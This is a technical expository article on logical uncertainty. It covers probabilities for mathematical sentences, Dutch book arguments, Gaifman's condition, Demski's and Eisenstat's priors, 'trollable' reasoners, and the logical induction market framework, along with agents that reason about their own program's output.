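# Logical uncertainty and reasoning about the outputs of one's own code

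## Facts that logic settles but the reasoner does not yet know

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things a reasoner already knows. More thinking could remove it, without any new observation. The standard example is a distant digit of pi. The definition of pi fixes every digit, yet a person who has to name the one in place 10^100 can do little better than give each of the ten candidates a probability of about one tenth. Yuan (2016) starts from this case in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* and stresses that the digit is fixed, not random, and that people merely lack the computing power to find it. Mathematicians routinely hold graded beliefs like this. Many think the Riemann hypothesis is probably true. Before trying any divisors, a mathematician would give a large number N a chance of about 1/ln N of being prime, or about one in 230 for a number near 10^100.

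The subject lies between logic and probability theory, and much of it also belongs to decision theory. One problem is what probabilities a reasoner should assign to such facts while it is still working them out. Another arises because a decision procedure is itself a computation. Its output is a fact of the same kind as a digit of pi, and the procedure may have to reason about that output before producing it.

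### Two ways of not knowing what a program will print

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference between empirical and logical uncertainty with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. Suppose an observer knows exactly which program the computer runs. If the program copies its input to its output, and someone out of sight set the input by tossing a coin, the observer is empirically uncertain about the output. If the program instead takes no input and prints the parity of the 87,653rd digit of pi, an observer who has never computed that digit is logically uncertain about the output. In both cases, the observer might reasonably give each of the two possible outputs a probability of one half.

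Thinking cannot reveal how the coin fell, so the observer has to look, but anyone can find the digit by doing the arithmetic. *New report* (2015), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a logically uncertain reasoner as one who knows a programming language and a program but not the program's output. Most practical doubt mixes both kinds of uncertainty. A weather forecaster, for example, is unsure about the present state of the atmosphere and about what the equations imply for any given state.

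It is easy to imagine a tossed coin having landed the other way up, but hard to say what a world would be like in which the 87,653rd digit of pi had a different parity. Determinism does not explain this difference, because, as Bloom and Demski point out in *Logical Uncertainty*, air currents and muscle movements may well have fixed the result of the toss too.

### Why the laws of probability leave no room for the doubt

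Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd". Garrabrant and colleagues give an argument of two lines, with a slightly different sentence about the same digit:

1. If φ is true, then "1+1=2" implies φ.
2. If X implies Y, then Pr(X) ≤ Pr(Y). So φ must be at least as probable as "1+1=2".

The first line holds even though the sum has nothing to do with pi, because "X implies Y" requires only that the axioms of arithmetic rule out X being true while Y is false. If the digit is odd, the axioms rule out its being even, and therefore rule out "1+1=2" being true while the digit is even. The second line is an ordinary law of probability. Y holds in every case where X holds, so Y is at least as likely as X. Since "1+1=2" has probability 1, φ must also have probability 1. If the digit is even, the same argument gives "the digit is even" probability 1, so φ has probability 0. Assigning φ a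 probability of one half therefore violates the laws of probability in either case.

The laws of probability constrain a reasoner by every implication that holds, including those it has not yet found, so they assume logical omniscience, meaning knowledge of every logical consequence of what one believes. Bayes' theorem, the usual rule for learning from evidence, makes the same assumption. Weighing evidence for a hypothesis requires knowing how probable the hypothesis makes that evidence, and as Bloom and Demski observe, this requires knowing what the hypothesis implies. For example, a physicist who cannot solve a theory's equations cannot apply the theorem to it exactly.

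A version of the problem arises without numbers in epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge. In many of its systems, an agent that knows a sentence also knows everything the sentence implies. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) notes that this closure under implication is only one form of the idealisation, because the systems may also close knowledge under logical equivalence or conjunction. Giving up one principle may therefore leave much of the omniscience in place.

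Assigning a probability of one half to each possible answer can lead to absurd conclusions, as Bloom and Demski show with a bet on the parity of a distant digit of pi. If P is the digit's real parity and Q is the other one, a bettor who does not know which is which gives each a probability of one half. But Q contradicts arithmetic, and in classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, including "I will win a billion dollars". So the bettor has at least an even chance of a billion dollars, and ought to pay up to $500 million for the bet. This is absurd, though each step follows a standard rule. Real bettors are protected because they cannot tell which parity is Q and so cannot carry out the derivation. A workable account of logical uncertainty must therefore let a reasoner give weight to a sentence that is in fact impossible without also giving weight to everything it implies.

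### Proof, and what the axioms leave open

The two-line argument applies only to sentences that the axioms decide. The axioms leave some sentences of arithmetic undecided, and a reasoner can be uncertain about those while obeying every law of probability. Distinguishing the two kinds of sentence takes a little formal logic, which can also be used to describe a program that reasons about itself.

A formal theory here consists of axioms that a computer can recognise and everything that follows from them. A proof is a finite chain of steps from the axioms to a sentence, with each step following a fixed rule. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard theory of the natural numbers. Its language refers only to numbers, but numbers can code strings of symbols, so PA can describe programs and their runs. If a program halts with a certain output, PA proves that it does, because the proof can follow the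 run one step at a time. So for any program that halts, PA proves or refutes the claim that it gives a particular output, and running the program long enough will show which.

Proofs are strings too, and checking one is a mechanical task. PA can accordingly express the claim that a given number codes a proof of φ. The sentence □φ states that some such number exists, or in other words that φ has a proof in PA. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the text *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, lists three facts about □ from which most of the later reasoning flows:

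- If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
- PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- PA proves □φ → □□φ.

The first holds because any proof can be written as a code and checked in PA. The second holds because joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ gives a proof of ψ. Proving the third means carrying out the argument for the first inside PA, which is long and tedious but straightforward.

The symbol ⊥ stands for a falsehood such as "0 is not equal to 0". A theory is consistent if it does not prove ⊥, so ¬□⊥ expresses the consistency of PA in PA's own language.

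PA also contains sentences that refer to themselves. According to the diagonal lemma, for any property of sentences that PA can express, there is a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. When the property is having no proof in PA, this gives Gödel's sentence G, for which PA proves G ↔ ¬□G. Programmers have a corresponding technique called quining, which lets a program contain a full description of its own source code and compute with it.

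Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that PA, if it is consistent, does not prove ¬□⊥. The proof is short once the three facts are in place:

1. By the choice of G, PA proves G → (□G → ⊥).
2. The first fact puts a □ in front of this sentence, and the second, used twice, distributes it. So PA proves □G → (□□G → □⊥).
3. The third fact supplies □G → □□G. Hence PA proves □G → □⊥, and with it the contrapositive, ¬□⊥ → ¬□G.
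4. Suppose now that PA proved ¬□⊥. It would then prove ¬□G, and so G itself. By the first fact it would also prove □G, which contradicts ¬□G.

PA settles the sentence about pi, but it does not prove ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent, and does not refute it either if what PA proves about numbers is true. A computer that looks for a contradiction in PA by checking one proof after another will, if PA is consistent, run forever without settling the question. The first line of the argument about 1+1=2 therefore fails for ¬□⊥, because ¬□⊥ may be true, but the axioms do not rule out its being false while 1+1 equals 2. In Yuan's account of the contrast, probabilities that obey all the laws can express doubt about whether PA is consistent, and can change when a reasoner comes to accept that it is, but they cannot express doubt about a digit of pi. Logical uncertainty proper is the doubt about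 the digit, which further deduction would remove. Nobody yet knows whether the axioms decide the twin prime conjecture.

The theorem also limits how far a reasoner that works in PA can vouch for its own proofs. For some φ, PA does not prove □φ → φ, "if φ has a proof, then φ". When φ is ⊥, for example, that sentence is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which PA does not prove. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □φ → φ only when it already proves φ.

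### What makes one probability better than another

If φ is true, 0.99 is in a sense a better probability than one half, but a person who said 0.99 without calculating anything would deserve suspicion. The usual standard for judging such probabilities is calibration, which Garrabrant and colleagues list among the properties of a good reasoner. A reasoner is well calibrated if, among the claims it gives probability p, a share of about p turn out to be true. If someone gives a probability of 30% to a set of claims and 80% of them are true, that person's probabilities are unreliable.

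Calibration doesn't require randomness, so it can be measured for claims whose truth values are already fixed. Someone who assigns a probability of one tenth to "the nth digit of pi is a 7" for a long run of values of n is well calibrated if about a tenth of those digits are 7s. The test needs many claims because a single digit either is a 7 or isn't, and has no frequency. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits are 7s over the whole infinite expansion. Yuan notes that the normality of pi, which would guarantee that every digit appears equally often in the long run, remains an open problem.

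Calibration is also a weak standard. Suppose a tenth of the digits in question are 7s. A reasoner that assigns probability one tenth to every claim that a digit is a 7 is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that has computed all the digits and assigns each claim 0 or 1, though the second knows far more. Calibration rules out misplaced confidence, but it doesn't specify how quickly a reasoner should improve on a correct average.

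### A program that has to choose

So far the unknown fact has been indifferent to the reasoner. Thinking about pi does not alter pi. A decision is different, and a small model brings this out. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, describes a deterministic program for the world that calls a deterministic program for the agent. The agent program can read the source code of both. Write U() for the world program, whose output is the payoff, and A() for the agent program, whose output is an action. One of the simplest worlds, which Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use as an example, offers the agent a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill:

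- If A() = 10, then U() returns 10.
- If A() = 5, then U() returns 5.

A is to return whatever makes the output of U as large as possible.

The empty brackets in U() mean that U takes no input. In an ordinary optimisation problem, the task is to find the input that gives a function its best result, as when a player at a games console looks for the best sequence of buttons. Replacing each call to A in U with A's own code would leave a single closed program with one fixed output. *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) starts from the fact that this leaves the agent no variable to set. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) raises the same difficulty for any deterministic procedure inside a deterministic environment. The procedure will select exactly one action, and it is unclear how to describe an environment in which it selects a different one.

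"A() = 10" is therefore a statement about a known program without inputs, like the statement about the program that prints a parity. A has no empirical uncertainty about it, because A has the source code. But A cannot find the answer by running that code. If A first ran A() to the end and then took at least one more step before returning an answer, a full run of t steps would also take at least t + 1 steps, which is impossible for any finite t. Running U doesn't help either, because U calls A. *From halting oracles to modal logic* makes the general point that an agent cannot run the universe that contains it, even if it has the universe's source code, and has to work out the consequences of its actions by abstract reasoning such as proof.

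Abstract reasoning can be quicker than running a program, so A might be able to prove a fact about its own action before it acts. Usually, though, A does not know what it will return until it has finished deciding. Nesov points out that such statements are odd because the agent usually cannot infer whether "A() = 10" is true, yet it can make the statement true or false as it likes. It can do this because A's reasoning about the question is part of the computation that determines the answer.

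An agent that met the assumptions of ordinary probability theory would be in a worse position. Demski and Garrabrant observe that a Bayesian agent that knows its own source code should already know its action, because such an agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth. Suppose the action is 10. Then Pr(A() = 5) = 0. To compare the two bills the agent might ask how likely a payoff of 5 is, given that it takes the five. The definition of conditional probability gives

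Pr(U() = 5 | A() = 5) = Pr(U() = 5 and A() = 5) / Pr(A() = 5) = 0/0,

which is undefined. A logically uncertain agent that still gives both actions some probability avoids the division by zero. It may run into related trouble all the same, in Demski and Garrabrant's view, because one of the two actions it is comparing remains impossible.

Conditional sentences show the difficulty without any probabilities. A can prove from the code of U alone that "if A() = 10, then U() = 10" and "if A() = 5, then U() = 5", and these rank the two bills correctly. But in classical logic, a conditional is true whenever its first half is false. If A returns 10, then "if A() = 5, then U() = 1,000,000" is as true as "if A() = 5, then U() = 5". If A returns 5, then "if A() = 10, then U() = 0" is true. An agent that acted on any true conditional it found could take the five dollars because of that last one, and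 taking them would make the conditional true.

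## Probabilities for mathematical sentences

The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is the Dutch book argument, which says that breaking them can cost money. The statistician Bruno de Finetti set it out as a game. A reasoner announces a price p for a bet that pays X. A gambler then picks a stake α, positive to make the reasoner buy the bet and negative to make the reasoner sell it, and the reasoner gains α(X − p) from the gambler. Suppose the reasoner sets a price of 0.6 for a bet that pays 1 if it rains, and 0.6 for a bet that pays 1 if it stays dry. The gambler sells the reasoner both bets for 1.2, pays out 1 whatever the weather, and keeps 0.2. Prices are incoherent if some finite set of stakes gives the gambler a profit in every possible state of the world. De Finetti proved that prices are coherent exactly when they are expected values under a single probability distribution.

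In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) consider bets on the sixth decimal digit of pi. The digit is 2 in every possible state of the world, so any price other than 1 is incoherent for a bet that pays 1 if the digit is 2. For example, a reasoner who has not worked out the digit might sell the bet for 0.1, and a gambler who has worked it out could buy it and gain 0.9 for certain.

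Under the Dutch book test, a reasoner's odds are incoherent if a gambler can choose bets at those odds that win in every possible state. Even odds on a tossed coin pass this test. A gambler who has seen the coin will win, but the same bets would have lost had it landed the other way. A digit of pi is the same in every possible state, so the test treats failing to calculate it as self-contradiction. A gambler who has deduced more than the reasoner can always exploit the difference.

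Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory, raised the difficulty in 1967, in a passage that Seidenfeld and his co-authors take as their starting point. To comply fully with the theory, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He was inclined to believe that this would lead to paradox, but could not prove it, and he offered no weaker rule.

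### Weakening the rules

I. J. Good had already suggested a weaker rule in 1950. Ordinary probability theory gives logically equivalent sentences the same probability, but Good required this of a person only once they had proved the equivalence. Ian Hacking (1967) similarly counted a state of the world as possible for a person unless they know that it does not obtain. A person may then assign a probability of 0.1 to a given value of the sixth digit until they do the calculation.

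Both proposals make coherence depend on what the person knows. Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience*, objects that this kind of coherence keeps little of the mathematical structure that made the theory useful, and brings the disputed notion of knowledge into the theory's foundations. Seidenfeld and colleagues challenge Hacking by asking what remains of the distinction between coherent and incoherent prices if the agent decides which states there are.

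Garber's own proposal came out of a puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers knew about Mercury's anomalous motion long before Einstein wrote his field equations, yet the anomaly supported the equations. If Pr(E) = 1, then Pr(T | E) = Pr(T), so evidence that is already certain cannot raise the probability of a theory T. Garber's answer is that discovering that T implies E raised the theory's probability. But an ordinary Bayesian already gives every logical implication probability 0 or 1, and so can't discover one.

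One repair would be to let a reasoner who finds that a hypothesis h implies e set Pr(e | h) to 1 and restore coherence as best it can. Garber calls this "evolving probability" and rejects it, partly because it doesn't determine how Pr(h) should change. If Pr(h) = 0.4 and Pr(h and e) = 0.3, the two must become equal, but the reasoner can lower the first to 0.3, raise the second to 0.4, or raise both to 0.5. The reasoner would also need separate rules for learning logical and empirical facts. And if e is old evidence, Pr(e | h) is already 1, so the rule changes nothing in the case that prompted it.

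Garber instead puts "h implies e" into the language as a new atomic sentence, written h ⊢ e, whose inner structure the probabilities ignore. The possible states are all the ways of assigning true and false to the atomic sentences of the problem at hand. Coherence then requires probability 1 only for tautologies, the sentences that come out true on every such assignment, and h ⊢ e may have any probability at all. The reasoner can learn it by ordinary conditioning. Garber thinks of this as a pocket calculator for a particular problem, as opposed to a scientific robot that speaks a universal language. To make ⊢ behave a little like implication he adds one constraint:

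Pr(A and B and A ⊢ B) = Pr(A and A ⊢ B).

Anyone certain of both A and A ⊢ B must be certain of B. This constraint is weak enough that it would also hold if ⊢ meant "and".

Eells (1990), in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, accepts the general strategy but finds Garber's version inadequate. He wants to weaken both of the usual axioms, which give logical truths probability 1 and make probabilities additive for logically incompatible sentences, because real scientists are not sensitive to all the facts these axioms cover. He thinks the axioms need weakening regardless of the old-evidence problem. He also points out that Garber gives little argument that learning T ⊢ E should raise the probability of T, rather than just that it can. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that no approach of this kind can solve the old-evidence problem. Even if Howson is right, Garber's device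 could still serve as a model of logical uncertainty. A more direct concern for that use is that the device still assumes knowledge of every tautology, and the truth table for a formula with 100 atomic sentences has 2^100 rows.

Haim Gaifman (2004) restricted the rules of inference so that two logically equivalent sentences no longer automatically count as the same sentence when a reasoner computes conditional probabilities. De Finetti (1974) had already allowed a reasoner to price some bets without pricing every logical combination of them. Seidenfeld and colleagues object that all such rules except Hacking's are too strict, because a person's ignorance of mathematics need not follow the boundaries that any of them sets. They also object that none of the proposals includes a decision theory, which seems to be a correct and serious criticism. Garber's reasoner could maximise its expected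 payoff over its local states, but its choices might then change with the list of sentences it had entered, and Garber leaves that list to the user.

### Measuring incoherence

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane prefer instead to admit that the reasoner is incoherent and measure by how much. Rounding a distribution to two decimal places and rounding it to ten may both produce incoherent prices, but not equally bad ones. Their measure divides the gambler's guaranteed gain by an escrow, a sum that reflects the size of the bets. The simplest escrow is the size of the stake. With that choice, a single price p for a quantity whose real value is the constant c has incoherence |c − p|, so a price of 0.1 for the bet on the sixth digit has incoherence 0.9.

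A reasoner with incoherent prices can still price new bets without raising its guaranteed rate of loss, and Bayes' rule often gives such a price. Suppose three exclusive and exhaustive events have prices 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which sum to 0.9 instead of 1. The reasoner has to price a bet on the third event against the first that is void if the second occurs. Bayes' rule gives 0.4/(0.2 + 0.4), or two thirds, and Seidenfeld and his co-authors prove that this price does not raise the guaranteed rate of loss.

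They also show how such a reasoner might learn about pi from data. A square inscribed in a circle covers 2/π of the circle's area, so a random point in the circle lands in the square with that probability. Good had imagined a helper, the "Statistician's Stooge", who could report the hits without revealing what region they came from. The statistician could then treat the hit rate as an ordinary unknown and remain coherent. In their example, the helper draws 10^16 points, and the statistician ends with probability above 0.999 that the rate lies in a range which, as the helper knows, makes the sixth digit of pi a 2. This method requires someone to decide what the statistician must not know. The incoherence approach doesn't require concealing anything. The reasoner starts with a spread of belief over a number that is in fact a constant and updates by Bayes' rule. With probability 1, its beliefs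 concentrate on 2/π and their measured incoherence falls to zero.

The approach can guide action, while the weakened rules can't. But the reasoner can't use the measure to check itself, since computing |c − p| requires knowing c.

### Coherence as a destination

Another response is to require only that a reasoner's probabilities approach coherence as it thinks for longer, rather than be coherent at every moment. Garber considered this unattractive because the theorems of probability would then apply only at the end of inquiry. However, it leaves the definite mathematical question of which distribution over sentences the reasoner should approach.

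Gaifman (1964) laid down conditions for such a distribution. Sentences that are true in every admissible model have probability 1. If two sentences are incompatible, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their probabilities. The remaining condition, which now bears his name, deals with "there exists" and "for all":

P(∃x ψ(x)) = the least upper bound of P(ψ(0) or ψ(1) or … or ψ(n)) over all n.

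Equivalently, the probability of a general law is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that its first n instances all hold. In *Assigning Probabilities to Logical Formulas* (1966), Scott and Krauss credit Gaifman with the theory for ordinary finite formulas and extend it to infinitely long ones.

The condition is attractive because it lets examples confirm laws. If a law starts with positive probability, its probability given its first n instances is P(law)/P(first n instances), and under Gaifman's condition this ratio tends to 1 as n grows. Writers on logical uncertainty call a distribution with this property Gaifman inductive. A law that starts at probability 0 stays there whatever the evidence, so a useful prior must also avoid ruling laws out in advance. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Marcus Hutter and colleagues formalized requirements of this sort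 for higher-order logic, which can also quantify over properties and functions. They proved that priors meeting all of the requirements exist, gave explicit constructions, and worked out when beliefs about finitely many sentences extend to suitable probabilities for all the others.

A probability distribution that satisfies Gaifman's condition can exist without being computable. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) considers the case where the language includes arithmetic and the axioms of PA have probability 1. Suppose ψ is a property that a computer can check for each number. If some number has it, PA proves ∃x ψ(x), which therefore has probability 1. If no number has it, PA refutes every instance, so every finite "or" of instances has probability 0, and by Gaifman's condition ∃x ψ(x) does too. Repeating this step for each additional layer of quantifiers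 shows that every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0, which leaves no uncertainty about arithmetic. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth, so no formula defines these probabilities either, and no computer can calculate them or even approach them by successive guesses.

Gaifman's condition causes the problem here, and it is easy to assume without noticing. In their 1982 framework, Gaifman and Marc Snir interpret every sentence over the ordinary natural numbers. Mercier and colleagues prove that fixing the domain this way already implies Gaifman's condition, given the other two conditions. Gaifman and Snir knew that their probabilities were undefinable and proposed calling a distribution definable if its restriction to simple empirical sentences is definable. Mercier and colleagues reply that this definition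 covers only beliefs about non-arithmetical matters, which defeats the purpose of including arithmetic.

### Sampling a theory at random

Abram Demski's prior of 2012 does without Gaifman's condition. It uses a random procedure that builds a theory one sentence at a time:

1. Start with the axioms of PA.
2. Draw a sentence at random, with shorter sentences more likely.
3. Add it if it is consistent with everything accepted so far. Otherwise discard it.
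4. Repeat from step 2 for ever.

The probability of φ is the chance that the finished theory contains φ. Every finished theory is complete, because for any φ the procedure eventually draws and accepts either φ or its negation. Every finished theory is also consistent, and averaging over complete, consistent theories gives coherent probabilities. Any sentence consistent with PA has a positive probability, because the procedure might draw it first.

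The prior also violates Gaifman's condition, because it gives positive probability to every sentence consistent with PA. If PA is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so is PA plus the sentence "PA is inconsistent", and the prior therefore gives that sentence positive probability. But PA proves of each particular number that it does not code a proof of a contradiction, so the reasoner is certain of every instance without ever becoming certain that no number codes such a proof.

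One would naturally want the reasoner at least to come to believe every true law whose instances a computer can check. Logicians call such laws Π1 sentences. In 2013, Will Sawin and Demski proved that a computable process which does this will disbelieve some true Π2 sentences. Π2 sentences, such as the twin prime conjecture, have the form "for every n there is an m such that …", followed by something a computer can check. A short argument for the result uses a sentence about the process itself. Let P₁, P₂, … be the estimates that a computer prints over time, and suppose that whenever the estimate for one sentence tends to 1, the estimate for any sentence that PA proves incompatible with it tends to 0. By the diagonal lemma, there is a Π2 sentence S which PA proves equivalent to "for every k and n, some estimate for S after the nth is below 1/k".

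1. Suppose S is false. Then from some step onwards the estimates for S never fall below some fixed 1/k.
2. That fact is itself a true Π1 sentence, so by assumption its estimate tends to 1.
3. PA proves that it is incompatible with S. So the estimates for S tend to 0, which contradicts step 1.

So S is true, and the estimates for S repeatedly drop towards 0. If they converge, they converge to 0. The argument works only if the estimates are computable, because otherwise "the estimates for S stay above 1/k from here on" would not be a Π1 sentence.

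### What a computer can reach

Mercier and colleagues also ask whether replacing truth with provability gives better results, and how much better. Their weaker rules require probability 1 only for sentences that PA proves, and additivity only for sentences that PA proves incompatible. Distributions that satisfy these rules exist and are computable in the limit. One construction goes through a list of all sentences and accepts each unless the theory built so far refutes it, in which case it accepts the negation. Accepted sentences get probability 1 and the rest get 0. Conditioning such a distribution never changes its probabilities, but a weighted mixture of several, each built from a different starting point, does respond to evidence. Demski's prior, which chooses sentences at random instead of following a fixed list, is also computable in the limit.

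A computer can approach probabilities that satisfy the weaker rules in the limit, but it cannot calculate them to any desired accuracy. If it could, it could go through all sentences and keep either each sentence or its negation, making sure that everything kept so far has positive joint probability. At least one of the two always qualifies. The result would be a complete and consistent theory that extends PA and that a computer can list, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out. A computer cannot approximate the probabilities from below either, because P(φ) and P(¬φ) sum to 1. A lower bound on one therefore gives an upper bound on the other, and the two bounds together would give the value to any accuracy.

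Mercier and the other authors regard limit computability as nearly useless in practice. The computer prints a sequence of guesses that converges, but no one ever knows how close the current guess is, or even whether it is too high. Statisticians also rely on limits, but they usually know something about the rate of convergence. The authors suggest dropping the demand that the reasoner know all of PA's theorems, and requiring only that someone who has learned A and learned that A implies B be certain of B. This is close to Garber's 1983 constraint.

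Demski's prior also lacks guarantees before it converges, which is a practical problem. A computer can approximate the prior by running a proof checker for t steps and treating whatever it has not yet refuted as consistent. Demski (2015), in *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification*, reports that the approximations discussed until then could behave quite unreasonably before they converged. Researchers looked for a version whose estimates would be right on average, meaning that among sentences with estimates between a and b at time t, the final probabilities should also average between a and b. They came to think that this was impossible but found no proof. Demski then tried treating the consistency check as a random event. In his example, the check has a one-quarter chance of declaring a set of sentences inconsistent at the first step and half the previous chance at each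 later step, for a total of one half. The reasoner then expects its estimates to drift neither up nor down on average. But real consistency checks are not random, and Demski admits that the actual drift might be quite predictable.

### Steering a reasoner by the choice of proofs

A reasoner can have computable probabilities if it knows only truth-table logic and learns theorems one at a time by conditioning on them, much as Garber proposed. Such a reasoner might seem likely to improve steadily, since everything it learns is true.

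If a reasoner considers two sentences A and B independent and gives each probability 1/2, the four combinations of truth values each have probability 1/4. Learning "A implies B" removes the case where A is true and B is false. A holds in one of the three remaining cases, so its probability falls to 1/3. Learning "A or B" instead removes the case where both are false. A then holds in two of the three remaining cases, so its probability rises to 2/3. If B is a theorem, both statements are also theorems, whether or not A is true. Someone who chooses which one to announce can therefore raise or lower the reasoner's probability for A without lying.

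Announcing both "A implies B" and "A or B" returns the probability of A to one half, but the announcer can use a new theorem each time instead. Each announcement that A implies a new, independent theorem with probability one half halves the odds on A. After ten such announcements, the probability of A is 1/1025. Twenty announcements of the form "A or B", each with a new theorem, then raise it to 1024/1025.

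Demski showed in 2016 that no computable prior of this kind recognises theorems well enough to leave the announcer no surprising ones, and he called such reasoners "trollable". To at least halve the odds on A, the announcer needs a theorem B whose probability given A is at most one half, since learning "A implies B" multiplies those odds by exactly P(B | A). If no such theorem existed, a program that answers "yes" to a sentence when its probability given A is above one half, and "no" otherwise, would answer "yes" to every theorem of PA and "no" to every sentence that PA refutes. No program can do this. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence R that PA proves equivalent to "the program answers no to R". If the program answers "yes", PA proves that it does and so refutes R, which means the answer should have been "no". If it answers "no", PA proves R, so the answer should have been "yes".

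So the announcer can always find a suitable theorem by searching through proofs and computing the reasoner's probabilities. The reasoner's probabilities are still computable after any finite number of announcements, so the announcer can repeat the method. Using it on the negation of A raises the probability of A. The reasoner's probability for A can swing between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever if the prior gives positive probability to every combination of sentences that truth tables allow and the announcer withholds any proof or refutation of A. Demski found that conditioning on □φ, the statement that φ has a proof, instead of φ does not solve the problem.

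Order matters less in ordinary Bayesian learning. In an example from Eells, a theory T has probability 0.5, which rises to 0.7 given E alone, 0.9 given F alone, and 0.8 given both. Learning E raises the probability of T if E comes first and lowers it if E comes after F, but the reasoner ends at 0.8 either way. PA has infinitely many theorems, so a reasoner learning them one by one never reaches a common endpoint where the order stops mattering.

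Sam Eisenstat found a prior that avoids this problem, and Demski published it in 2018. It uses a process that draws sentences one after another from a fixed distribution μ, which gives every sentence a positive chance, and skips any sentence that contradicts the earlier draws by truth-table logic. The process eventually draws A or ¬A, and the probability of A is the chance that it draws A. When someone proves a theorem φ, the reasoner conditions on "the next draw was φ" rather than on the weaker statement "φ is true". The proof affects the probability of A only by ruling out some later draws.

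As long as the announcements don't contradict A, the next draw is A with probability at least μ(A). So the announcer can never push the probability of A below μ(A) or, while ¬A remains possible, above 1 − μ(¬A). The probabilities also converge. Whether A or ¬A is drawn first depends almost entirely on a limited number of draws, nearly all of which come from a finite set of sentences. Once the announcements have excluded every combination of those sentences that they will ever exclude, further announcements hardly change the probability of A. If the announcer eventually announces every theorem of PA, the limit is coherent.

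The bounds on the announcer are loose for long sentences. If μ halves with each added symbol, a sentence of 50 symbols has a μ of about 10^−15, and the announcer can still move the sentence's probability almost anywhere for a long time. There is also no useful limit on how long this kind of convergence takes. In 2016, two years before Demski published Eisenstat's prior, Garrabrant and colleagues had already returned to the betting test and limited the gambler's computing power, so that a reasoner only has to withstand gamblers who can compute their bets in reasonable time.

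## The logical induction criterion and its algorithm

In the classical Dutch book, a gambler can beat a reasoner by knowing a single logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. Garrabrant and colleagues limited the gambler's computing time and also changed what counts as beating the reasoner. The reasoner's probabilities are considered bad only if a gambler can keep winning without limit while risking no more than a fixed sum. A reasoner that has not yet worked out the sixth digit of pi may lose several bets on it and still pass the test, as long as it eventually corrects its price.

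### Prices, proofs and worlds

A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. A belief state is a finite list of sentences, each with a rational number between 0 and 1 that is both the reasoner's probability for the sentence and the price of a share in it. Sentences not on the list have price 0. A market is a computable sequence P₁, P₂, P₃, … of sets of prices, one set for each day. If P₇(φ) = 0.4, anyone may buy shares in φ from the reasoner on day 7, or sell shares to it, at 40 cents each.

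The reasoner has to write out its beliefs to separate what it already believes from what it could work out. Most people know that 1+1 is even, but they have to count to tell whether a long sum of ones is even. Garrabrant and colleagues picture a large spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day. The reasoner fills it in one column at a time.

A deductive process supplies the proven sentences as a computable sequence of finite sets, D₁, D₂, D₃, …, each containing the one before. In the standard example, Dₙ is the set of theorems of PA with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner tries to assign accurate probabilities to sentences before the process reaches them.

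A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is propositionally consistent if it respects "and", "or", "not" and the other connectives, so that "φ and ψ" is true exactly when φ and ψ both are. A world is plausible on day n if it is propositionally consistent and makes every sentence in Dₙ true. This condition is weak, because sentences about "all" or "some" numbers count as atoms with no inner structure. A plausible world may make "every number is even" true and "3 is even" false until the deductive process releases a theorem that connects them. Garber's pocket calculator treated "h implies e" in much the same way. But a computer can check this weak condition by truth table for any finite set of sentences, whereas no computer can check in general whether a set of sentences is consistent with PA.

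Prices on a given day don't have to respect even the truth tables. The worlds serve only to value what a trader holds.

### Traders

A trading strategy for day n is a list of orders. Suppose a trader buys three shares of φ at 40 cents and sells two of ψ at 30 cents. It pays $1.20 and receives 60 cents, so the trade costs 60 cents on balance and can be written as −0.6 + 3φ − 2ψ, where φ and ψ become 1 or 0 in any particular world. The number of shares may depend on the day's prices and on all earlier ones, which gives the general form

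T = ξ₁·(φ₁ − Pₙ(φ₁)) + … + ξₖ·(φₖ − Pₙ(φₖ)).

Here ξᵢ is a formula for the number of shares of φᵢ to buy, where a negative number means a sale. Each bracket is the value of a share minus its price.

A trader is an infinite sequence of strategies, one for each day. It is efficiently computable if some program writes out the strategy for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n³.

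One simple trader compares the price of φ with the price of ¬¬φ. If φ costs 50 cents and ¬¬φ costs 70, it buys 0.2 shares of φ and sells 0.2 shares of ¬¬φ. The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the holdings cancel out and the trader keeps 4 cents. It can do this without estimating whether φ is true or interpreting what φ means.

A trader only has to find one fault in the combined prices, which Garrabrant and colleagues regard as an important difference from other methods that combine many experts. In Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, for example, a predictor weighs all computable hypotheses by their simplicity and past success, and each hypothesis has to predict the data.

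### Exploitation

The value of a trader's holdings on day n depends on which of the worlds plausible on that day is used. In a given world, it is the trader's cash plus $1 for each share of a sentence that is true in that world. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all the worlds plausible on each day, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

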